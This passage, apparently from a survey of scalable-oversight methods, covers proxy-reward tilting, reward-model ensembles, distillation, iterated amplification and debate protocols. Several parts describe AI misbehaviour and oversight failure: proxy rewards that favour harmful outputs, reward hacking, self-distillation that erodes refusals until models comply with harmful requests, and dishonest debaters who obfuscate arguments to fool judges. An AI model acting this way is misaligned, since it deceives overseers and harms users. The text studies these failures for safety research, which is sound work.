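Their alternative, Best-of-Poisson, is best-of-n with a random n. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If u is a response's percentile by proxy score, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging this over the random n gives:

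(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1))

The tilted distribution multiplies the probability by a factor proportional to e^(λu), where λ sets the strength of the tilt. Best-of-Poisson's multiplier is similar because its extra factor, μu + 1, changes slowly compared with the exponential. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average proxy score and found that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy was never more than 0.007 nats above the minimum. Ordinary best-of-n is also close. The same calculation gives an excess of about 0.02 nats for best-of-2, 0.005 for best-of-10, and 0.0001 for Best-of-Poisson with an average of ten draws.

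These figures assume that proxy scores are uniformly distributed, which developers can arrange by replacing each score with its percentile. The match is then with a policy tilted by percentiles, which can differ from one tilted by the original scores. Both policies are tilted by the proxy rather than by true reward, so a close match doesn't correct the proxy's errors. Khalaf and colleagues address these errors by stopping at the number of draws where true reward peaks, but finding this number requires knowing the true rewards of a sample of responses.

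### Better inference on a wrong reward

A small example shows why accurate inference can make a bad reward model more harmful. Suppose a base policy has three possible responses:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The proxy scores the first two responses correctly but scores the harmful third one highest. With β = 1, the exact tilt by the proxy multiplies the base probabilities by 1, e and e². Normalizing gives probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, so the average true reward is 0.379 − 2 × 0.343 = −0.31.

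Now suppose that inference is less accurate and the policy moves only as far as it would if every reward were half as large. The table compares this policy with the exact tilt and with the base policy:

| | True reward when tilting by the true rewards | True reward when tilting by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.55 | −0.31 |
| Tilt with rewards halved | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Base policy, no tilt | 0.10 | 0.10 |

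Better inference raises the average true reward from 0.10 to 0.55 when it uses the true rewards, but lowers it from 0.10 to −0.31 when it uses the proxy. A developer who measured only the divergence from the proxy's tilted distribution would rank the three policies in the wrong order, because the divergence is zero for the exact tilt, 0.08 nats for the halved tilt and 0.27 nats for the base policy.

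The losses from the wrong reward and from rough inference therefore cannot simply be added. Switching from the exact tilt by the true rewards to the exact tilt by the proxy adds 0.86 to the loss, and making inference less accurate then subtracts 0.27. In the opposite order, less accurate inference adds 0.18 and the proxy then adds another 0.41. The total is 0.59 either way, but whether rough inference counts as a loss or a gain depends on the order.

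Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so the example also explains why a stronger KL penalty can help when the reward model is poor.

### Ensembles as rough posteriors over rewards

A Bayesian overseer would consider many reward functions instead of relying on one. Developers can approximate this by training an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, usually with different random seeds, and treating the models' disagreement as uncertainty. They can then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

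Suppose five reward models agree with the true rewards on the first two responses in the example. Four score the third response 2, and one scores it −2. The average score is 1.2, and the exact tilt by the averages has a true reward of 0.09. The lowest score, −2, happens to be correct, so tilting by the lowest scores gives the full 0.55. If all five models score the third response 2, every rule gives −0.31.

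Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold reward model and incorrect labels on a quarter of the comparisons. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement almost eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, both rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

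Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores once a policy had moved away from that data, a disagreement that an ensemble can use. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both worked better than single reward models. But policies still exploited errors that all the members shared.

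Shared errors are hard to avoid because every member learns from the same labels. If hurried raters prefer confident answers, all five reward models will learn to prefer them too, and their agreement will look like certainty. An ensemble can represent some of the uncertainty the comparisons leave unresolved, but it cannot show that the comparisons are biased.

### Language models compared with an exact Bayesian reasoner

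*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models fall short of exact Bayesian updating when they infer a traveller's preferences without calculating an explicit posterior. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user preferred. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There were only 624 possible users, so a program could apply Bayes' rule exactly.

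After five rounds, the exact Bayesian program chose the user's preferred flight in 81 per cent of new cases. Eight unmodified language models scored between 37 and 58 per cent, and most barely improved after the first round. Guessing would score 33 per cent. People scored 47 per cent on a subset of the users.

The researchers then trained three of the models in two ways. Some copies learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user would choose. Others learned from the exact Bayesian program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds:

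| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian program's guesses were better training data than the correct answers. One plausible reason is that early rounds provide too little evidence to work out the correct answer, whereas the program's guess always follows from the evidence available.

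The skill also transferred to other tasks. Without further training, the Bayesian-taught Gemma model scored 66 per cent on hotel recommendations, compared with 53 per cent for the copy trained on correct answers and 37 per cent for the original. In a shopping task with real products, the figures were 73, 61 and 54 per cent. The researchers could not build an exact Bayesian program for the shopping task because there were too many possible preferences to specify.

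Exact updating lost its advantage when Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. Every assistant did worse, and the Bayesian-taught language models did better than the exact program. The program still updated exactly, but it wrongly assumed that people always choose according to fixed preferences.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether the trained models had learned to update beliefs or only to imitate the program's choices. The Bayesian-taught Gemma model agreed with the exact program on 84 per cent of choices, compared with 69 per cent for the copy trained on correct answers. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with the program, it usually favoured the program's second choice.

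The researchers also trained linear probes to read the program's beliefs from the models' internal activity. After four rounds, the decoded beliefs had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the exact posterior in the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 in the other model. Transplanting beliefs from the first model into the second made the second agree with the program more often, though still less often than the first did. The second model therefore had less accurate beliefs and made poorer use of them. The evidence that the Bayesian-taught model acts on its decoded beliefs is only partial, because when a model's beliefs were easier to decode accurately in a given case, its choices in that case were no closer to the program's.

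Newer models do much better on simple problems. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a table of past cases and asked them to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case and make a decision under stated costs. With at most one relevant feature, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors when allowed to reason first. Errors appeared as the number of features rose. With five features, most of the regret for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from inaccurate probability estimates.

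Sun and colleagues divide regret into a part due to the stated belief and a part due to the decision. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of a disease, and treating a healthy patient or leaving a sick one untreated each counts as a loss of 1. If a model reports a 60 per cent chance, its belief implies treatment, which has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for no treatment. The belief part of the regret is therefore 0.4. If the model nevertheless recommends no treatment, the decision part is −0.4 and the total regret is zero, so a test that scored only decisions would miss both errors.

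Even when given the probabilities, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the best action only 87 to 90 per cent of the time. With moderate reasoning, it did so reliably.

Some of the measured belief errors may come from a different but reasonable assumption about the data. In the benchmark, the probability of an outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not say so. The measured belief loss fell when the researchers instead calculated the correct answers from which specific features were present. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found something similar with biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor initial beliefs. But starting assumptions cannot explain every departure from Bayes' rule. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that the order of the examples in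 a prompt can change language models' predictions, though order should not affect an exact Bayesian reasoner when it carries no information.

Training can reduce these errors, but which ones it reduces depends on what it rewards. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for accurate probabilities, the models' decisions did not necessarily improve, and rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions without a corresponding improvement in the stated probabilities. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on the test using the same question format as the training.

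## Distilled models in place of slow deliberation

Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the guesses of a Bayesian program that compared 624 possible users, and the models learned to produce such guesses in a single pass. Distillation can also compress slower procedures, such as a person's deliberation with a team of AI assistants. The distilled model is cheaper to run, but it may reproduce the procedure's answers imperfectly (the amortization gap is one form of this loss), and it also learns any mistakes the procedure makes.

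### Iterated amplification step by step

In iterated amplification, a model trains on answers that an expert puts together with help from copies of that model. One puzzle that Christiano and colleagues used shows how this extends the model's abilities. A fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the model must say where a given item lands after up to 63 applications of the rule.

Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 20 applications. The expert asks the model where item 5 ends up after 10, and the model says item 31. The expert then asks where item 31 ends up after 10 more, the model says item 12, and the expert answers 12. Four processes run at the same time:

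1. The expert answers a sample of questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model, the "human predictor", learns from these records to imitate the expert.
3. The predictor takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the first model's help.
4. The first model trains to give those answers immediately, without any subquestions.

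At first the model answers at random, so the expert can answer only questions about two or three applications, which can be done without help. Once the model has learned these, the expert can use it to answer questions about four to seven applications, and the range doubles again with each further stage.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Models trained with amplification learned to solve all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly, but training took about twice as much computation per question because amplification had to generate its own training answers.

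The researchers made other simplifications besides replacing the human expert with a program. They chose puzzles with known answers so that they could check the results, but the method is meant for problems where nobody can. They trained their model to copy the amplified answers, but they expect many real applications to learn a reward function from those answers instead. The training questions already covered every subquestion the expert would ask. For real problems, a designer would have to arrange this.

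### How errors add up

Throughout training, the model was less accurate than the combination of predictor and model that it imitated. At each level of difficulty, that combination was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one level easier, because it relied on several of the model's answers all being correct.

Suppose an answer depends on ten sub-answers, each wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is:

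1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

If each of the ten depends on ten more, there are 100 sub-answers at the bottom, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 87 per cent. These figures are lower if errors tend to occur together and higher if errors cause further errors. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) found that the test error of small fine-tuned models can grow faster than linearly with the number of reasoning steps.

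Some errors never reach the final answer. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), wrong sub-answers often carried over into the combined answer, but the model sometimes corrected them while merging, in effect by solving the whole problem again with the sub-answers as hints. An explicit check can also help, as in Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path puzzle, where the expert asked the model for the next point on the path and then tested whether a link to it existed. This test catches steps along links that don't exist, but not steps that make the path longer than necessary.

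Voting can do much more when errors are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that divides a task into tiny steps and samples answers to each step until one answer leads by k votes. If there are two candidate answers and each sample is right with probability p, then:

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p at 0.98 and k at 3, the error rate per step falls from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 118,000, and the chance of at least one error in ten steps falls from 18 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent. With k at 5, a million steps have a 99.6 per cent chance of containing no error.

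By the same formula, voting fails when the model is wrong on a step more often than it is right. If it gives the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the right answer wins only 23 per cent of votes with k at 3, and 2 per cent with k at 10. *LEAD* (2026) observed this failure on the Checkers Jumping puzzle, where extra votes on a few hard steps kept producing the same wrong answer. Voting works well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because errors are rare at every step.

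An average error rate of 2 per cent is not enough to predict whether redundancy will help. Voting removes nearly all the errors if the model gets every question wrong 2 per cent of the time, but none if it always gets the same 2 per cent of questions wrong.

### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried decomposition on a task that takes people many hours. A simple algorithm cut a novel into sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The model then summarized groups of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two.

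Judges compared each high-level summary only with the lower-level summaries from which the model had written it. Reading the whole book would have made each judgement more than 50 times as expensive. But a faithful summary of a mistaken summary looks correct to such a judge. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw too little of the chapter to know this and reported a marriage proposal, which a judge at the next level up would have had no reason to question.

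For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but its average was well below the average for human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. Part of the difference may instead arise because raters who had read the book could notice omissions that the judges of individual steps could not.

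Training on the upper levels did not solve the problem. A model trained only on the first group of sections and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level, and the last version of the largest model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the version before it. Part of the reason is probably that each round of training changes the lower-level summaries, so at the upper levels the model has to summarize text unlike any it has trained on.

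Wu and colleagues left out the distillation step, in which a single model would learn to summarize a whole book directly. This step would have needed a model that could read far more text at once, and it would have saved little because summarizing the individual sections took most of the computation.

### Distilling a judge

A later experiment did combine decomposition with distillation, using model judges. *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023) introduced a procedure in which a model splits a task into subtasks, solves each one and merges the results. A judge might score a response for accuracy, clarity and relevance before giving an overall verdict. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran this and other slow procedures on unlabelled examples, then trained the same model to give the results immediately. The distilled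 models did better than the original model's immediate answers, and some did better than the slow procedure.

Where a task had a single right answer, the researchers ran the slow procedure several times and kept only examples with consistent results. This removes random errors from the training data, but a mistake the model makes every time will pass the filter.

Training a reward model on a judge's verdicts is also a form of distillation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) measured what is lost by training two policies to summarize Reddit posts, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the judge for both. For the first policy, the judge compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned to predict its preferences. For the second, the judge itself scored every new summary from 1 to 10 during training. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the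 probability the judge gave to each, so a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8 gave 7.4.

The baseline was a model trained only on example summaries. Compared with the baseline's summaries, people preferred the first policy's 68 per cent of the time and the second policy's 74 per cent. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one scored by the judge 60 per cent of the time. Both differences were statistically significant.

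Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model may have learned the judge's preferences imperfectly. It had also become "stale", because it had trained only on summaries from the initial policy but had to score summaries from a policy that kept changing. The experiment does not separate these effects. It also changed the judge's task from comparing two summaries to rating one, which may have affected the result.

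Direct scoring requires running the judge on every response throughout training, so developers may have to use a smaller judge. In this experiment, the small judge agreed with human preferences on 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for a much larger PaLM 2 judge. Even so, the policy trained on the small judge's direct scores did at least as well as the one trained on the large judge's distilled preferences, which beat the baseline 71 per cent of the time.

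### Long reasoning compressed into an immediate answer

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Multiplying two five-digit numbers, for example, takes about seventy intermediate tokens, according to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The paper describes training a model to predict the internal states of a teacher model that writes out its steps, so that the trained model could answer without writing them.

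*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) used a simpler method that removes the written steps a few at a time and retrains the model after each removal. The resulting models multiplied large numbers almost perfectly without showing any working, while models trained only on final answers struggled even with four-digit numbers. On school mathematics word problems, a model with 7 billion parameters scored just over 50 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-4 when it had to answer immediately.

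Multiplication follows the same procedure every time, which may be why it was easier to compress than the word problems. Yu and colleagues' method also worked for some tasks, such as ignoring irrelevant information in a question, but The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reports that it failed for chain-of-thought reasoning. Jiang, Lu and colleagues write in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that direct distillation from a strong reasoning model to a weaker one often fails, because the weaker model can imitate the teacher's reasoning but fails when it has to reason on its own.

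Even when the model's immediate answers are correct, it may not have reached them by the steps it learned from. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) tested models on arithmetic problems and concluded that they do not always work through the steps internally. Changing how a problem was presented also affected their answers.

Distillation can also alter reasoning that remains visible. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can make a model express less uncertainty as it reasons, which can make its reasoning worse. An oversight system that sends cases to people when the model expresses doubt will send fewer if the model stops expressing it.

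### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A distilled judge can be as accurate as its teacher and still make different mistakes. Suppose each gives the right verdict on 90 of 100 responses. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong about the same ten, but disagree on 20 if they have no errors in common. In the second case, safeguards that a developer built by studying the teacher's mistakes would not protect against the distilled judge's.

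Fidelity is the rate at which a student model's outputs match its teacher's. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that student image classifiers often differed greatly from their teachers, even when the students were large enough to copy them exactly. In one experiment where teacher and student had the same architecture, adding artificial images to the training data raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy on new images. An imperfect copy can be more accurate than an exact one because it doesn't reproduce all the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was a much more accurate group of models, higher fidelity came with higher accuracy.

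Later results are also mixed. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students never fully matched their teachers, but those with higher fidelity gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship in language models, and a negative one on two sets of mathematics problems. Without an answer key, an overseer can't tell whether a student that departs from its teacher has corrected a mistake or made one.

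Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, criticizes the "retention assumption" that a student that matches its teacher's benchmark score has also kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Wang defines the loss in some other behaviour as the average difference between teacher and student on the inputs where that behaviour matters. If a teacher declines to answer eight of ten unanswerable questions and its student declines only two of the same eight, they differ on six of the ten. A benchmark with no unanswerable questions would not detect this difference.

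The paper lists nine kinds of loss, including poorer calibration, changes in which requests a model refuses, and worse performance on rare cases. In one example, researchers tested models that analyse computer code by rewriting programs in ways that should not have changed the models' answers. They found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62 per cent that accuracy had not revealed. Under deliberate attacks, the students' performance fell by up to 285 per cent more than their teachers'. These are maximum figures, and typical losses may be smaller.

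Wang proposes a "Distillation Loss Statement", in which developers would report what they tried to preserve, what the student lost and why they consider the loss acceptable. Wang does not argue that students should copy everything, since some of a teacher's behaviour may be undesirable.

### Fewer ways of being right

A benchmark score can hide a loss of variety in a model's outputs. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied a method in which one model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy sees a correct solution, often one the model wrote earlier, and the student copy learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that solution.

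They compared this with reinforcement learning that rewards every correct answer equally. The table shows average results on science questions in four subjects:

| Model and training method | One answer is right | At least one of 16 answers is right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
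| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation gave better single answers, but extra attempts helped much less. The last column needs some caution because the questions were multiple-choice. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99 per cent of the time, so a model can do well on this measure partly by being unsure.

Guessing cannot explain the results of a second task, in which models had to find a path of at least 11 points through a network. Several routes were correct, some easier than others. The self-distilled models did well on networks like those in training but used the fewest kinds of route. When the researchers removed links from some of the routes, these models failed almost completely.

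Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the loss with a formula for the policy that self-distillation would ideally produce. It multiplies each answer's original probability by:

e^(average log(probability with a demonstration / probability without one) / (1 + β))

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 30 per cent of the time and by another 10 per cent, so that three-quarters of the correct demonstrations use the first method. If seeing a method doubles its probability and halves the other's, self-distillation without a penalty raises the ratio of the first method's probability to the second's from 3 to 6. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally leave the ratio at 3, because both methods earn the same reward.

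In this example, an equal mix of demonstrations would also keep the ratio at 3. But when the researchers supplied varied demonstrations from other models, the students still used few kinds of route, so the formula does not explain the whole effect. It also assumes a fixed teacher, whereas the teacher in the experiments changed along with the student.

Losing variety also weakens the redundancy that could stop errors from adding up. Voting and best-of-n both depend on some samples being right when others are wrong, but a model that nearly always takes the same approach will tend to repeat the same mistake.

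### Drift over repeated rounds

When developers repeat self-distillation, each student becomes the next teacher, and small changes can accumulate. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) began with two 14-billion-parameter models and 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. The teacher copy's prompt included the request and a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent". The model learned to reproduce the teacher's answer without the cue, and the updated model then wrote the next answer.

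After 80 to 120 such updates, the models complied with nearly all of the harmful requests in a separate benchmark. The controls help to identify the cause:

| Training | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Repeated self-distillation with "Excellent" | 26% → 94% (Phi-4), 31% → 97% (Qwen3) |
| The same with "Do not help with my request" | Fell or stayed about the same |
| The same with "Excellent", but the original model always the teacher | Did not rise |
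| Ordinary training on the original model's 20 safe answers | Fell slightly |
| Repeated self-distillation on random harmless requests | Did not rise |

Neither the safe answers alone nor a single fixed teacher caused the change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly alters the first few words of an answer, on which much of a model's tendency to refuse depends, and that repetition makes this alteration larger. They found that the models' predictions had changed most at the start of their answers, but they consider this explanation preliminary.

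The headline figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported results from the stage of training when compliance on a validation set was highest. They also found harmless requests that caused the same drift, but only by searching for ones whose updates would make harmful answers more likely. The effect was usually weaker, though still large, when the cue was praise from a simulated user who accepted refusals. Scores on mathematics and instruction-following did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

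Repeated training on a model's own outputs does not usually have such effects. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and then trained each generation on text from the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth generation or later. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials that used documents as training data. In one trial that used chat responses, amplification turned into decay when the researchers added two examples to the initial 24. Strong amplification tended to make the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing mostly emojis.

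Roe and colleagues found reliable amplification only when they used direct preference optimization to favour the model's recent outputs over the original model's, and continued training the same model each round. Amplification mostly disappeared when they restarted every round from the original model. In both studies, drift was strongest when the model kept its earlier changes and its training targets changed with it. The studies used different methods and measured different traits, so this pattern is only suggestive.

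Iterated amplification has both features, since one model keeps training on answers that it helped to produce. But in Christiano and colleagues' puzzles, the expert could look up basic facts, such as where one application of the rule sends an item, and always received the correct answer, so each round of training drew on facts known to be true. There may be few such facts for questions about policy or research strategy, and the expert would have to rely on their own judgement to prevent the drift.

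## Short debates in place of optimal play

In iterated amplification, an answer can depend on hundreds of sub-answers, and a mistake in any of them may carry through to the final answer. Debate also breaks a question into smaller claims, but the judge follows only the branch that an opponent disputes. Irving and colleagues proved that, under optimal play, following this one branch is enough to settle any question in PSPACE.

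### One path down the tree

A small version of the prime-counting debate shows why. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven, with four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second, and they continue in the same way:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
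| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Until then, the judge only had to confirm that each pair of counts added up. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false count to follow. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the primes below a trillion takes only 40 rounds.

The number of rounds limits what a debate can settle. If Alice makes one statement and Bob cannot reply, the judge can settle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked quickly. If Bob can reply once, Alice wins only if her statement survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another reply to account for. Irving and colleagues show that a fixed number of rounds corresponds to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly broad problem classes, and that covering all of PSPACE requires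 more rounds for longer questions.

A long debate can take little of the judge's time. In the method behind the 23-bit figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice writes out the value of every gate in a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has about a million gates, the judge reads only 23 bits: Bob's 20-bit address for the gate, the gate's value and the values of its two inputs. Alice still has to write about a million bits. Developers who stop a debate after three rounds are shortening the debate itself, and the theorem does not cover that saving.

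### What practice replaces

Real debates depart from the ideal in three ways, and each puts a different assumption at risk:

| Ideal | Replacement | Assumption at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters who never miss their best move | Prompted or trained language models | If a claim is false, the opponent can find the flaw |
| Play until the judge can check the disputed step | Two or three short speeches each | The last disputed claim is simple enough to check |
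| A judge who is always right about that step | A weaker model or a hurried person | The final check is correct |

For example, if the debate about how many primes are below a trillion stopped after two rounds, the judge would have to count the primes in a range of 250 billion numbers.

When the judge is fallible, extra rounds can lead to more true claims being rejected as well as more false ones being caught. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a related setting in which one model defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. In one of their examples, an organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. A schedule that violates one of its ten requirements will survive five accurate checks 59 per cent of the time, and twenty checks 12 per cent of the time. But if the organizer wrongly fails 2 per cent of the requirements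 that a schedule meets, a faultless schedule will survive five checks 90 per cent of the time and twenty checks only 67 per cent of the time.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Even very capable debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

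Both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false, but neither has a known method for finding it in a reasonable time, so Bob has to guess. If he picks one of the nine true claims, every claim below it will also be true and Alice will win. If she repeats the trick at each level, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim in all of the first three rounds. Such arguments also arose spontaneously in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

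*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) avoids the problem by removing the recursion. The debaters write out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from exponentially more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these arguments can be long. A model that proposes a software change would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The method also assumes that such an argument exists and that people judge its individual steps correctly.

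Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but gives Bob the easier task of estimating how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, rather than finding the flaw. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses if she is wrong. A human judges the claim at the bottom of the tree.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each claim is then 90 per cent likely to be true, although the probability that all ten are true is zero. Alice does not know which claim is false either, so she will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again at the next level, the error there will be at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from the deception.

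However, Bob can also attack a true argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ · ε, where ρ is small. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a proof has 100 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 100. The protocol rejects a true claim when only unstable arguments support it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake.

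They prove that, for any fixed strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that needs "comparable" computing effort, but the bound on that effort includes large factors. One is 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks with depth, to 1/ρ^(d+1) for d levels. With ρ at 2 and five levels, this is 1/64, and Bob has to keep his errors well below it. The proof also assumes that one model can correctly answer every claim in the honest argument, and that human judgement is right at the bottom level. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original preprint's main theorem, which had relied on a faulty definition of stability.

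### Experiments before 2026

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, where a search program could play close to optimally. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. In the debates, one side argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels. The honest side won on 88.9 per cent of images, where winning meant beating all nine possible false digits. It won on 74.4 per cent when the dishonest side did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

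Debates in ordinary language were less successful at first. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that in 2022, human debates of one or two turns about QuALITY passages did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer and the judge can usually ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that replacing weak AI debaters with skilled humans made judges more accurate, but the same change in consultancy made them less accurate.

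*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also reported gains, with language models as the debaters. Both studies hid the source passage from the judge. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) added tasks with no hidden information, such as mathematics and code. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting text that the judge could not read.

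Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat, because researchers often assigned the adviser a wrong answer to defend.

### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. One model plays both the proposer, which solves a problem and defends its solution, and the critic, which says whether it agrees. Each gets two turns. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline uses the same solutions but has no critic.

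The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answer keys. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions:

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone by debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
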